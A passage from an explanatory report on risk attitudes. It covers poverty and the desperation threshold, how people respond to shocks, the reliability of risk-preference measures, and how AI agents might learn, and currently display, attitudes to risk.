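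The size of the stakes strongly affected participants' choices. In an early round at the lowest stakes, about a third chose one of the two boldest options. About 8% did at the full stakes, and only one person out of 118 did in the hypothetical version. Wealth had hardly any effect, although it varied greatly within the sample. At the full stakes, richer farmers were no bolder than poorer ones.

Logarithmic utility doesn't fit these choices. The average household owned about 22,000 rupees' worth of property. Someone with that much wealth and logarithmic utility would have picked a toss for 10 or 190 rupees, the second-riskiest option. Three-quarters of the participants picked safer tosses, either for 30 or 150 rupees or for 40 or 120. They behaved as if the game were separate from everything else they owned. Perhaps it was partly separate, since 69% of their wealth was land, which a farmer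 can't easily spend in a bad month. Binswanger accepts that choices in a one-off gamble may reflect how hard it is to borrow as well as attitudes to risk.

Poor farmers also appeared less risk-averse in the games than in interviews. When interviewers asked the villagers about imaginary farm incomes, more than 60% were classified as severely or extremely risk-averse, compared with about 8% in the paid game at full stakes. The interview results varied with the interviewer.

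At low stakes, people who received more money from relatives and others were less risk-averse, which Binswanger takes as a sign that such transfers work as insurance. People who had won earlier coin tosses also took more risk in later ones, even though the earlier results didn't change the odds. Binswanger suggests that farmers may similarly be slower to invest after a run of droughts, even if they are no poorer than before.

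### The desperation threshold

Studies that look for a steady trend in risk taking as wealth rises may miss a reversal among the poorest people. Poor people buy fewer shares but more lottery tickets than rich people. *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2026) accounts for both with the desperation threshold model, which assumes that some basic needs are all or nothing. For example, a tenant who pays 90% of the rent can still lose their home.

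Suppose rent of 600 is due tomorrow. A tenant who has 650 can take a coin flip that wins 300 or loses 100. On average it gains 100, but losing would leave her 50 short, so she refuses. Another tenant has only 350, and can take either a sure 200 or an even chance of 300 or nothing. The sure 200 is more than the gamble's average of 150, but it leaves him 50 short and facing eviction. The gamble gives him a 50% chance of keeping his home. An agent with a cautious default would take the sure 200 for him, which guarantees the outcome he most wants to avoid.

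Both tenants are maximizing expected utility, and they could have the same S-shaped utility function, which is nearly flat where money can't yet secure the basics, steep around the point where it can, and flatter again above that point. De Courson and his colleagues therefore describe a change in how people respond to risk, not in their taste for it. An agent that recorded the second tenant as "risk-seeking" would misunderstand him and gamble with his money even once the rent was safe.

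Almost all laboratory experiments support the model. Participants have to reach a minimum number of points, and they switch to the riskier option when the safe one wouldn't earn them enough. These tests are artificial, and several had fewer than ten participants.

*The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the model's first author, also collects field evidence. In Bangladesh, farmers could grow rice to eat or jute to sell, and jute was riskier. Both large farms and the smallest ones planted a larger share of jute than medium-sized farms. Du Buisson de Courson warns that the thesis's informal search for studies will have favored those that fit the model.

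In *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (2025), De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle used monthly surveys of 472 adults in Britain and France over a year. Each month, people made seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a sure sum that rose from €100 to €700. Anyone who gambled more than four times had turned down a sure sum larger than the gamble's average payoff of €400.

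| Answers from | Never gambled | Gambled more than four times |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| The 5% with the lowest income relative to housing and energy costs | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| The 5% who felt least secure | 23.7% | 12.0% |

Extreme caution and extreme risk taking were both more common among people with the fewest resources, though the rise from 6.0% to 8.4% could be chance. The model also predicts a V-shape, with risk taking falling as resources shrink, then rising below a threshold. The researchers found this pattern when they measured resources by people's own fear of losing their home, job or livelihood and fitted two straight lines, but did not find it clearly when they used income and costs or fitted a smooth curve. There is strong evidence that poor people vary more in their risk taking, but weaker evidence of a sharp switch at the threshold.

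Desperate risk taking may also be rarer in real life than in questionnaire answers. Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues (2026), in *Living on the Edge*, surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people in France with very low incomes. Most of those just above the threshold put safety first. Cheating, stealing and similar risks came up only in rare cases of severe hardship with no outside help. Many people got through bad months with support from relatives or institutions, so an agent that saw only a bank balance could easily misjudge which side of the threshold someone was on.

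One worry is that the model could explain any result, since it allows poverty to raise or lower risk taking. Du Buisson de Courson replies that some patterns would count against it, such as risk taking peaking at middle incomes, and that it makes definite predictions in laboratory tests. That reply is fair for the laboratory, but the model is much harder to test in everyday life, where nobody knows exactly where a person's threshold lies.

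It also doesn't obviously solve the risk-income paradox. Poor countries presumably have more people below the threshold. If that raised their average risk tolerance, the poorest people there should often be the boldest, but Bouchouicha and Vieider found that risk tolerance rises with income in poor countries too.

### Disasters, violence and financial crises

Sudden misfortune might push people toward or past a threshold, and the evidence on how it affects risk taking is mixed. Baumann counted 58 studies of various shocks. About half found that people became less willing to take risks, a quarter found that they became more willing, and the rest found no effect or mixed results.

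Some of the clearest evidence for increased caution comes from Kenya, where post-election violence interrupted a survey of more than five thousand young people. *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences* (2019) compares hypothetical lottery choices by people who had different exposure to the violence when they were surveyed, and finds a sharp rise in risk aversion. According to a 2016 version of the paper, the share of people who were extremely risk-averse rose by more than 80% immediately after the crisis.

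Natural disasters also often make people more risk averse. Cameron and Shah, in *Risktaking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, ran games for real money in rural Indonesia and found more risk aversion among people who had recently been through a flood or an earthquake. Constantino, d'Adda and colleagues (2024), in *Global Evidence of the Impacts of Natural Disasters on Economic Preferences*, found the same pattern on average across 64 countries, and it was strongest among people without good safety nets.

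A flood in Australia had the opposite effect. Du Buisson de Courson describes a 2014 study by Page and colleagues, who compared homeowners with large losses to neighbors whose houses stood just above the waterline. The flooded homeowners took more risk in a gambling task, and those with the worst losses took the most. This fits the desperation threshold, but it also fits prospect theory, which predicts that people who feel they are in the middle of a loss will gamble to recover it. Many other studies record who was exposed to a disaster but not how much they lost or had since recovered, so they can't show whether different losses explain the different results.

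Why people's risk taking changes matters more to an agent than how much it changes on average. Cameron and Shah found that their participants had come to expect more disasters, and they attribute the participants' caution to this change in belief. *Violence and Risk Preference* reports that people in Afghanistan had a preference for certainty that expected utility theory can't explain. The preference was stronger in people who had been exposed to violence and had also just been asked by the researchers to recall a frightening experience, so it depends partly on what is on a person's mind.

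Financial crises raise the same difficulty. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found in 2011 that economic events in people's youth may have lasting effects on the risks they take. But someone who has lived through a crash may invest cautiously because they expect lower returns, not because they have become more risk-averse.

People's willingness to take risks can change even within a month. According to the thesis, Akesaka and colleagues found that people in the United States and Japan who depended on a monthly payment took more risk in the days before it arrived. Another study of low-income Americans found no change around payday. *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) concludes from the wider literature that people's risk attitudes persist over time but are only moderately stable.

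### Following an attitude that hardship produced

A street trader has savings of 500, no insurance and no way to borrow. Her AI agent can order this week's stock from her usual supplier, for a sure profit of 380, or from a cheaper supplier who delivers only half the time, for an even chance of a 1,000 profit or none. If she has logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth as much to her as a sure 366, so she prefers the usual supplier. With savings of 50,000, she would prefer the cheaper one. She is cautious here only because she is poor, which raises the question of whether her agent should act on that caution.

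The best reason to do so is that she really is poor. An agent that orders from the cheaper supplier raises her average profit by 120 but leaves her with no profit half the time, and she has to live through those weeks. It doesn't give her the savings or insurance that would make the gamble a good one. She may also understand her position better than any outsider. In the British and French surveys, the relationship between people's own sense of security and their choices fit the model better than the relationship between their income and costs and their choices.

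It is unclear why an agent should disregard a user's attitude to risk because of what caused it. A rich user's boldness also has a cause, often a family that could pay for mistakes, yet nobody proposes that his agent should act as though he were poor. Overriding only the attitudes of people with little money would give them less say over their own affairs than everyone else has.

But caution can also help keep people poor. Du Buisson de Courson cites a study of 17,000 Swedes in which those with less money were less likely to put their savings into shares, even after the researchers accounted for how much they saved, and so may have missed out on long-run growth. If the trader faced the same choice every week for a year, the cheaper supplier would earn her about 6,000 more on average. An agent that copies her caution would pass up that gain more reliably than she would herself, and it may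 do so for millions of people in her position. However, she might run out of money in the first month, before the extra earnings added up, and a bolder agent wouldn't solve that problem the way a loan would.

An agent has more reason not to follow a person's risk attitude when that attitude comes from a passing state. Akesaka and colleagues asked people about gambles with consequences for the rest of their lives. Being short of money for a few days is a poor reason to change one's mind about such gambles, and people might well not stand by those answers on reflection. The same is true of caution that lasts only while a frightening memory is fresh. If the attitude comes from a belief about the odds, the agent can offer better information, though a villager who expects another flood may be right.

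So an agent should usually respect the trader's caution this week, but treat it as a response to her present situation rather than a fact about her character. If it stores "prefers the safe supplier" as a permanent setting, it will keep holding her back after she has savings. There is some evidence that people change this way. Schroyen and Aarbu's comparison of six countries, which the thesis also describes, found that people chose riskier options where the welfare state was more generous.

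The agent can also look for ways to reduce the risk. If it orders half the stock from each supplier, the trader gets a sure 190 and an even chance of another 500. This is worth about 406 to her, more than either supplier alone, and her average profit rises from 380 to 440.

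## How well a person's considered risk attitude can be learned

To respect the trader's caution, an agent has to find out how cautious she is, and preferably how cautious she would be after thinking it over. Researchers measure risk attitudes mainly by asking people to rate themselves, by recording how often they do risky things, and by having them choose between lotteries. Self-ratings are quick and draw on a lifetime of experience. Everyday behavior is closest to what an agent will do for someone, but it depends on opportunity, since a person without a car can't drive recklessly. Lotteries give everyone the same options with known odds, which almost never happens in daily life.

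### Reading a switching point

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) introduced a widely used lottery task, a list of ten choices between a safer option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both options have a 10% chance of paying their higher prize. The chance rises by 10 percentage points with each row, so the last row is a choice between a sure $2.00 and a sure $3.85. Nearly everyone starts with the safer option and ends with the riskier one, and the row where they switch indicates their risk attitude.

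In row 4 the safer option pays 16 cents more on average, and in row 5 the riskier one pays 18 cents more, so a risk-neutral person chooses the safer option in the first four rows and then switches. A user with square-root utility, who would sell an even chance of 1,000 for 250, chooses the safer option in the first six rows, although in row 6 this costs her 51 cents on average. The p-squared user, who would also sell for 250, switches at the same row, so this list doesn't distinguish the two users either.

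Holt and Laury ran the list at three American universities, mostly with students, and paid each person for one row, picked at random. Participants did the list for these small sums, then for sums 20 times as large. Some only imagined the larger sums, some played for them in cash, and others did both. The second column below translates the number of safe choices into the report's usual gamble, assuming that utility is a fixed power of money.

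| Safe choices | Value of an even chance of 1,000 | Small sums, paid | 20 times larger, imagined | 20 times larger, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 (risk-seeking) | above 547 | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 (about neutral) | 442–547 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 (risk-averse) | 309–442 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 (risk-averse) | 115–309 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 or more (risk-averse) | below 115 | 17% | 15% | 39% |

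At small stakes, about two-thirds of people were risk-averse. At larger stakes, 81% were risk-averse when the money was real, but only 56% when it was imaginary. People seem not to foresee how cautious they will become when a lot of money is at stake. Those who made choices about both real and imaginary large sums always did the imaginary ones first, which could have affected their later choices, but sessions with only one of the two showed no sign of this.

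A developer who asks new users about imaginary investments may therefore end up with agents that are too bold. The error can also go the other way. The Indian villagers Binswanger studied looked far more cautious in interviews about imaginary farm incomes than in paid games. A fixed correction, such as making every agent a little more cautious than its user's answers imply, would thus be hard to justify. Hypothetical answers are still of some use, since the Global Preference Survey's series of hypothetical choices predicted paid choices, though only for modest sums.

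The list is also coarse, since a person who makes six safe choices could have any certainty equivalent between 115 and 309. In the first round, 28 of 212 people switched back to the safer option at least once, which is hard to reconcile with any consistent risk attitude.

### How far the methods agree

If self-ratings, everyday behavior and lotteries all measured the same attitude, people who scored as bold on one would usually score as bold on the others. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* with 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36, who each spent a day in Basel or Berlin completing 39 measures. The table gives the average correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

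| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Self-ratings with one another | 0.20 |
| Reports of risky behavior with one another | 0.18 |
| Lotteries and similar tasks with one another | 0.08 |
| Self-ratings with reports of behavior | 0.13 |
| Self-ratings with lotteries and similar tasks | 0.06 |
| Reports of behavior with lotteries and similar tasks | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.06 is close to useless for telling individuals apart. If scores follow a bell curve, the one of two strangers who reports a higher risk tolerance will also take more risk in a lottery task about 52% of the time. Results from different tasks were also barely related to one another, and a ranking of everyone by their average position across the tasks looked almost random.

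The self-ratings did better. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from the 39 measures, a single score for what they have in common. It came mainly from the self-ratings and was also related to real activities such as smoking. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which reuses the data, reports that the scores of 109 people retested six months later correlated at 0.85 with their earlier ones. So people seem to have a fairly stable disposition toward risk, but measuring it this well took dozens of questionnaires and tasks.

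In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) confirmed the pattern on a much larger scale, with 358 measures and 579,114 people. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, at 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for reports of behavior and only 0.25 for lotteries and similar tasks. The average correlation between measures was 0.17. A common benchmark for two measures of the same thing is a correlation of at least 0.5 (*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*).

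Random error can't explain all of this disagreement. If a self-rating with a reliability of 0.61 and a lottery task with a reliability of 0.25 measured the same attitude, they should correlate at about √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39. Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of around 0.1 or less between different types of measure. The types must therefore be measuring largely different things, so a developer has to decide which of these the agent needs.

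A person's willingness to take risks also varies by area of life. Someone may leave little time to catch a flight but be very careful with a pension. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a German survey that asked people about their willingness to take risks in areas such as driving, health and money. Answers for different areas correlated at about 0.5, and one underlying trait could account for around 60% of the variation. A general rating is therefore a sensible starting point, but an agent that books travel and also manages savings would need to learn the person's risk attitude in each area separately.

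### Choices people take back

None of these methods shows whether people would stand by their answers. A considered preference is one a person still holds after understanding the options and reflecting on them, so a hurried choice from a price list may not be one. Some researchers have therefore shown people where their choices conflict and let them revise those choices.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), 596 Cornell students made hypothetical choices about retirement investments that determined how much they would have to live on each year from age 65. In one version of the task, they chose between a safer and a riskier plan, both of which began with a coin flip. If the flip went badly, either plan led to a second flip between $108,000 and $52,000 a year. If it went well, the safer plan paid a sure $150,000 and the riskier plan led to a second flip between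 $225,000 and $108,000.

The students also saw the same plans as final odds:

| Annual spending | Safer plan | Riskier plan |
|---|---|---|
| $225,000 | – | 25% |
| $150,000 | 50% | – |
| $108,000 | 25% | 50% |
| $52,000 | 25% | 25% |

Among the 237 students who returned for a second session, 26.1% had initially chosen the safer plan in one format and the riskier plan in the other. The researchers put such conflicting answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students could change either answer, both or neither. The researchers did the same with pairs that already agreed, to check that students weren't changing answers just because they were asked.

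Students revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs and 1.9% of the others. Across six such principles of consistency, the share of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4% to 8.4% by the end of the second session, two to four weeks later. Circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the random variation in students' choices fell by 70%.

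The experiment showed no systematic change in the students' average risk aversion, although the estimate is imprecise. So reflection may make a person's attitude easier to see without making it bolder or more cautious, and this experiment gives developers no reason to move a default in either direction. However, the students were decades from retirement, and the check with matching pairs is weaker than it looks, because someone who feels pressure to be consistent has no reason to change a pair that already agrees.

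In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied a situation closer to that of a person with an AI agent. They asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, whether they would like a rule to make certain choices for them. About 85% accepted each of six standard rules of rational choice, such as transitivity, which picks A over C for anyone who prefers A to B and B to C. About 10% accepted rules that recommended the opposite. Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

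When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the violations, people changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the contradiction as it was in 37%. The researchers conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards.

Two newer papers limit that conclusion. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzed the data one rule at a time and compared the revisions for each rule with those for its opposite. It found good evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules: transitivity, and the rule that removing an option you didn't want shouldn't change your choice. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, though the effects were smaller.

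Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design more substantially. They left out the absurd opposite rules, which might have made the standard ones look good by comparison. They also chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules, such as this pair:

| Chance | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
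| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and Lottery 2 only 38%, so Lottery 1 is better on the odds alone. But someone who picks Lottery 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing and learning that Lottery 2 would have paid €30, so a person who hates regret might reasonably prefer Lottery 2.

In a study of 237 people, Herweg and colleagues found that about 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and rejected the rule. The rest were mistakes. These clear cases made up about a quarter of all response patterns, since most people didn't break a given rule and some gave answers that were hard to interpret.

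The disagreement affects what an agent should do with a user whose choices don't fit expected utility theory. Independence is the rule that separates Buchak's theory from expected utility, and Bayle and colleagues found no sign that people see their violations of it as mistakes. So an agent that fits a utility curve to such a user's choices and treats the deviations as noise could be ignoring a real preference. Correcting circular preferences is safer, though Herweg and colleagues found that people sometimes defend those too.

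### Whether there is a settled attitude to find

Perhaps the methods disagree because people have no settled risk attitude and make one up when asked. Two findings support this explanation. Holt and Laury describe experiments in which people demand a high price to sell a lottery but offer a low price to buy one, so the same people look risk-seeking as sellers and risk-averse as buyers. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with the task.

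People's risk attitudes after reflection may depend on how researchers organize that reflection. Two experiments included the rule that if two lotteries share an outcome, changing that outcome in both shouldn't change which one you prefer. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 82% of people wanted this rule to choose for them, compared with 40% in Herweg and colleagues' version.

It is more plausible that people have a broad tendency and work out the details when they need them than that they invent their attitudes from scratch each time. If they started from scratch, the general factor wouldn't correlate at 0.85 over six months, and the students in Benjamin and colleagues' study would have had no reason to leave nearly all their consistent answers unchanged. A user might be definitely risk-averse, while the difference between 250 and 320 as a price for the 1,000 gamble reflects only the wording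 of the question.

Benjamin and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman's suggestion that a person's underlying preferences are a description of what matters most to her, which she can accept or dispute. On this account, her preferences needn't be fully formed before anyone asks about them. An agent could then give the user its estimate in plain terms ("you'd usually pay about 50 more for a refundable ticket") and let her correct it. It should also keep the estimate as a range, and ask before acting when the two ends of the range would lead to different decisions.

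### Thirty years of cautious choices

Even a user with a stable risk attitude can give an agent contradictory instructions. Someone saving for retirement, for example, can be cautious about each year's return or about the sum she ends up with, and her instructions may differ depending on which she has in mind.

Suppose a saver has 10,000 and thirty years until retirement. Each year she can choose a safe fund that grows by 2% or a stock fund with an even chance of gaining 25% or losing 12%. Like the p-squared user, she values money in proportion to the amount and gives a 50% chance of doing better a weight of only 0.25. She therefore values a year in the stock fund at −12% + 0.25 × 37% = −2.75%. That is worse than 2%, so she picks the safe fund. If she decides this way every year, she retires with about 18,100.

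Now suppose she applies the same weighting once, to the final sum. After thirty years in the stock fund, the average result is about 66,100 and the median is about 41,800. With her weighting, the gamble is worth about 33,100 to her, which is far below the average but still far more than the safe 18,100. That value already accounts for the roughly 18% chance that the stock fund leaves her with less than the safe fund. An agent that applies her caution every year will give her a result she would reject if she applied the same caution to the thirty years as a whole.

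The conflict depends on the source of her caution. If she had logarithmic utility and weighted probabilities at face value, she would choose the stock fund for one year and for all thirty. So the agent needs to know which kind of caution its user has, which it can't learn from a price list.

Real fund menus present both views side by side. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce one from the brokerage Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014:

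| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Growth of $10,000 | $389,519 | $676,126 | $892,028 |
| Maximum loss | −14.0% | −32.3% | −44.4% |

A saver who looks mainly at the bottom row will choose differently from one who looks mainly at the row above. One stretch of history can't show how badly things might have gone, and a saver who would panic and sell after losing 44% is right to care about the bottom row. But her agent shouldn't infer what she wants for her retirement from how she reacts to a bad year. It could show her the likely range of final sums next to the likely worst year, point out that her choices conflict, and ask which she would give up.

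### Teaching an agent its user's attitude

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three ways of fitting an agent to its user's attitude to risk. The agent can imitate her past behavior, follow her own description of her attitude, or build a model of her preferences from her choices between options. Whether the agent should copy her attitude at all is a separate question.

In imitation learning, the agent either reproduces a person's past behavior or infers what she was trying to achieve and applies that to new cases. An investment agent could learn from the user's trading history, which is directly relevant and doesn't depend on her memory. But records rarely show which alternatives she considered. Someone who always gets to the airport three hours early may be afraid of missing flights, or her bus may run only twice a day. Imitation also copies her mistakes, including those she would correct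 if somebody pointed them out.

The simplest method is for the user to tell the agent her risk attitude. She can ask it to book a table and "be risk averse", and it can ask her questions, such as whether she would accept a longer layover for a lower chance of missing her connection. This works only if she knows her own attitude and can describe it. Language models also tend to apply instructions too broadly, so an agent told to be cautious about restaurants might also invest her money too cautiously.

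In preference modeling, a user compares options and developers fit a function that predicts her answers. Developers already train language models this way, using ratings from many people. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on it to learn risk attitudes, because the comparisons would usually be between hypothetical lotteries, which have all the weaknesses described above.

*Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz, 2023) tested a well-known learning method of this kind in simple grid worlds and also points out that the comparisons may contain no information about risk. Suppose a user compares a trip that arrived on time with one that missed its connection. She prefers the first, as anyone would. Her answer doesn't indicate how large a chance of missing the connection she would accept to save three hours. To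 learn that, the agent must ask her to compare gambles with stated odds.

Clatterbuck and colleagues' own proposal starts with the same 0-to-10 self-rating that the Global Preference Survey used. The answer puts each user in one of five classes, and each class comes with typical behavior:

| Self-rating | Class | Arrival before an international flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
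| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The agent then adjusts based on what it observes and on simple feedback, such as whether a layover was too long, and it doesn't apply what it learns about flights to decisions about money or health. The evidence on reliability supports starting with a self-rating, but the link from the rating to the agent's behavior is weak. Self-ratings hardly predict choices between gambles, so a user who rates herself an 8 hasn't necessarily asked for an agent that leaves little time to catch a flight. Fixed classes also depend on an 8 meaning the same in every country. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that the framework needs more research, and suggest that some users might even be happier with an agent whose risk attitude differs from theirs.

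They also set aside what they call deep preferences, those that would best satisfy a person's values, because these are the hardest to find out. Reconsideration experiments offer a partial way to learn about them. If an agent notices that its user paid extra for flexibility on one trip but refused to on a very similar one, it can show her both choices and ask whether she intended the difference. It would have to ask neutrally, because users might otherwise agree with whatever it seemed to expect.

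### What better answers cost

Suppose users' certainty equivalents for the 1,000 gamble average 400, and one user's answers to a price list imply 250. Since lottery tasks have a reliability of about 0.25, the best estimate of her true certainty equivalent is about 363, only a quarter of the way from the average to 250. An agent that acted on 250 would be too cautious for most people whose answers imply that figure. A more reliable estimate takes more questions.

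If she did five such tasks, with independent errors, and again averaged 250, the reliability would rise to about 0.63 and the best estimate would fall to about 306. With ten rows per task, she would have to make fifty choices to reach roughly the reliability of one typical self-rating. The agent would still learn more from those choices about how she chooses between gambles, which the self-rating mostly doesn't measure.

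Asking people to reflect on their choices takes even more time and money. In each session, Benjamin and colleagues' returning students made 37 choices and then reviewed about 40 conflicts, matching pairs and circular preferences. The two surveys took them just under two hours in total, and the researchers paid them $40.25 per session. Few people would do this to set up a travel assistant, though it might be reasonable for an assistant that manages a pension.

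An agent can try to learn a user's risk attitude by watching what she does instead of asking her, but this requires a lot of personal data. To interpret a purchase, the agent needs to know what else was on offer, what she could afford and whether she was happy with the result. It also learns slowly about the decisions that matter most, because someone may book forty flights in ten years but choose a pension fund only once.

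## The risk attitudes AI agents have now

Until an agent learns how much risk its user wants to take, it acts on the risk attitude it already has. Sun and colleagues' experiment, which separated misreading a danger from accepting it, also compared these attitudes with people's. Six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Max and Grok 4) each did three tasks 100 times, and 100 people did the same tasks.

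### One attitude in three tasks

In the first task, participants steered a drone across a grid while a hidden wind pushed it off course, then rated the danger from 0 to 100. Those who spent more of their moves correcting for the wind, and fewer flying toward the goal, counted as more cautious. In the second task, participants watched a patient's vital signs change, scored the patient's risk, and assigned one of five levels of urgency. In the third, they saw recent prices for three assets, rated the market risk, and divided money among the assets. Those who put more into the most volatile asset counted as bolder.

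Sun and colleagues sorted all the decisions into five categories, from most cautious (1) to boldest (5). For each model and task, they fitted a curve showing the average decision at each level of reported danger. They measure risk attitude by the curve's average height, so a model doesn't count as cautious just because it rates every situation as dangerous.

| Rank | Drone | Triage and investment |
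|---|---|---|
| 1 (most cautious) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 4 | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max |
| 6 (boldest) | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 |

The five models other than Grok 4 come in the same order in all three tasks. If the orders were random, five models chosen in advance would have about a 1 in 14,400 chance of matching in all three. Leaving out whichever of the six fits worst raises the chance to at most 1 in 2,400. The models' order is much more consistent than people's is across different lottery tasks.

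Grok 4 was the boldest drone pilot and the most cautious at triage and investing. It was also the least consistent within a task. At similar levels of reported danger in triage, it made its most common choice 66% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 always made the same choice. The drone results are the hardest to interpret because participants rated the danger only after flying. A reckless pilot might rate the grid as more dangerous because it hit several walls, which would make it seem to have accepted a danger it hadn't foreseen.

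People ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models clustered near the human average. Some of this difference comes from sample size, since six people drawn at random from a bell curve would cover only about half the range that 100 people do. Each person also had at most 15 minutes per task, so individual scores are probably noisy, which spreads people out further. But if the models' range is as narrow as it looks, someone at either end of the human range can't get a well-matched agent by switching between these six models.

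### Whether safety training makes models cautious

Sun and colleagues suggest that the models are so alike because of alignment training, in which developers adjust a model to behave as people want. Averaging the judgments of many human raters could produce an average risk attitude. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't compare any model before and after the training.

In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) further trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behavior. Before this training, most of the model's answers about its own risk preference were risk-neutral. After training on all three qualities, 98% were risk-averse. The trained model also put less money into risky investments, and telling it to love risk didn't easily undo the change.

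The training also made the model more cautious in a task that wasn't about its own choices. The model read companies' earnings calls and scored their investment plans. Its average score was 0.124 before training, 0.050 after training for harmlessness alone, and 0.001 after training for all three qualities, which means the model trained for all three expected companies to increase investment by almost nothing on average.

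This is good evidence that alignment training can make a model cautious, but that effect doesn't explain the narrow band. If every developer's training had it, models should cluster at the cautious end of the human range, but Sun and colleagues found them near the middle. In their own survey of 30 models, Ouyang and colleagues found attitudes ranging from risk-averse to risk-seeking, with a general lean toward caution.

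*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) reports a much smaller effect. The researchers gave two models a 13-question investor questionnaire before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

| | No instruction about risk | Told to be bold | Told to be cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
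| Llama 3.1 8B, before tuning | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after tuning | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before tuning | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after tuning | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

Both models became slightly more cautious but stayed in the questionnaire's "average" class. They also shifted more when told to be bold than they had before tuning, which fits poorly with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that caution is hard to undo. The two studies used different training data, so the effect may depend on what a developer trains for, and knowing only that a model has been through "alignment" may not be enough to predict it.

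### Models that compute the average

All six models Sun and colleagues tested now have successors. Mikaelson and colleagues offer a different explanation for why recent models are alike. When faced with a gamble, newer models increasingly calculate and choose the option with the highest average payoff.

One of their tests had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure number of tokens. Rescaled to a prize of 1,000, the certainty equivalents were about 379 for GPT-4.1, 465 for GPT-5.1 and 475 for GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral model would be at 500, but the sure offers were in whole tokens, so the test can't distinguish 475 from neutral. Older models came closer to neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure offers at once, both of which make the calculation easier.

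Older models could usually do the arithmetic too. When most of them chose the option with the lower average, they had nearly always calculated the averages correctly but gave more weight to some detail of the scenario. Newer models do this less. Among answers that picked the higher average, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found a similar difference between models built to reason, which tend to maximize the average payoff, and conversational models, which respond more to how a choice is worded.

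*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) seems to contradict this, since all twelve models tested were risk-averse. Buchanan and Foster described investments by their expected return and standard deviation, and required each model to answer with a single letter. The most cautious model penalized risk nearly four times as heavily as the least cautious. By their estimates, Qwen3 8B would choose a fund with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% over one with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, while Ministral 3 8B would choose the safer fund.

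The results are compatible if a model's risk attitude depends on whether it calculates before choosing. Most of Buchanan and Foster's models were older or smaller, and none had the chance to reason before answering. If the lack of reasoning explains the difference, an agent might be cautious when it decides quickly in the middle of a long task and risk-neutral when it reasons through the same choice. A developer who tested only one of these modes would set the wrong default for the other.

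Risk neutrality is a risk attitude, and it doesn't suit everyone. The street trader with few savings preferred the sure profit from her usual supplier, but a risk-neutral agent would order from the cheaper, unreliable one. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that the near-neutral models don't account for the fact that extra money benefits people less the more they have.

### Exceptions to neutrality

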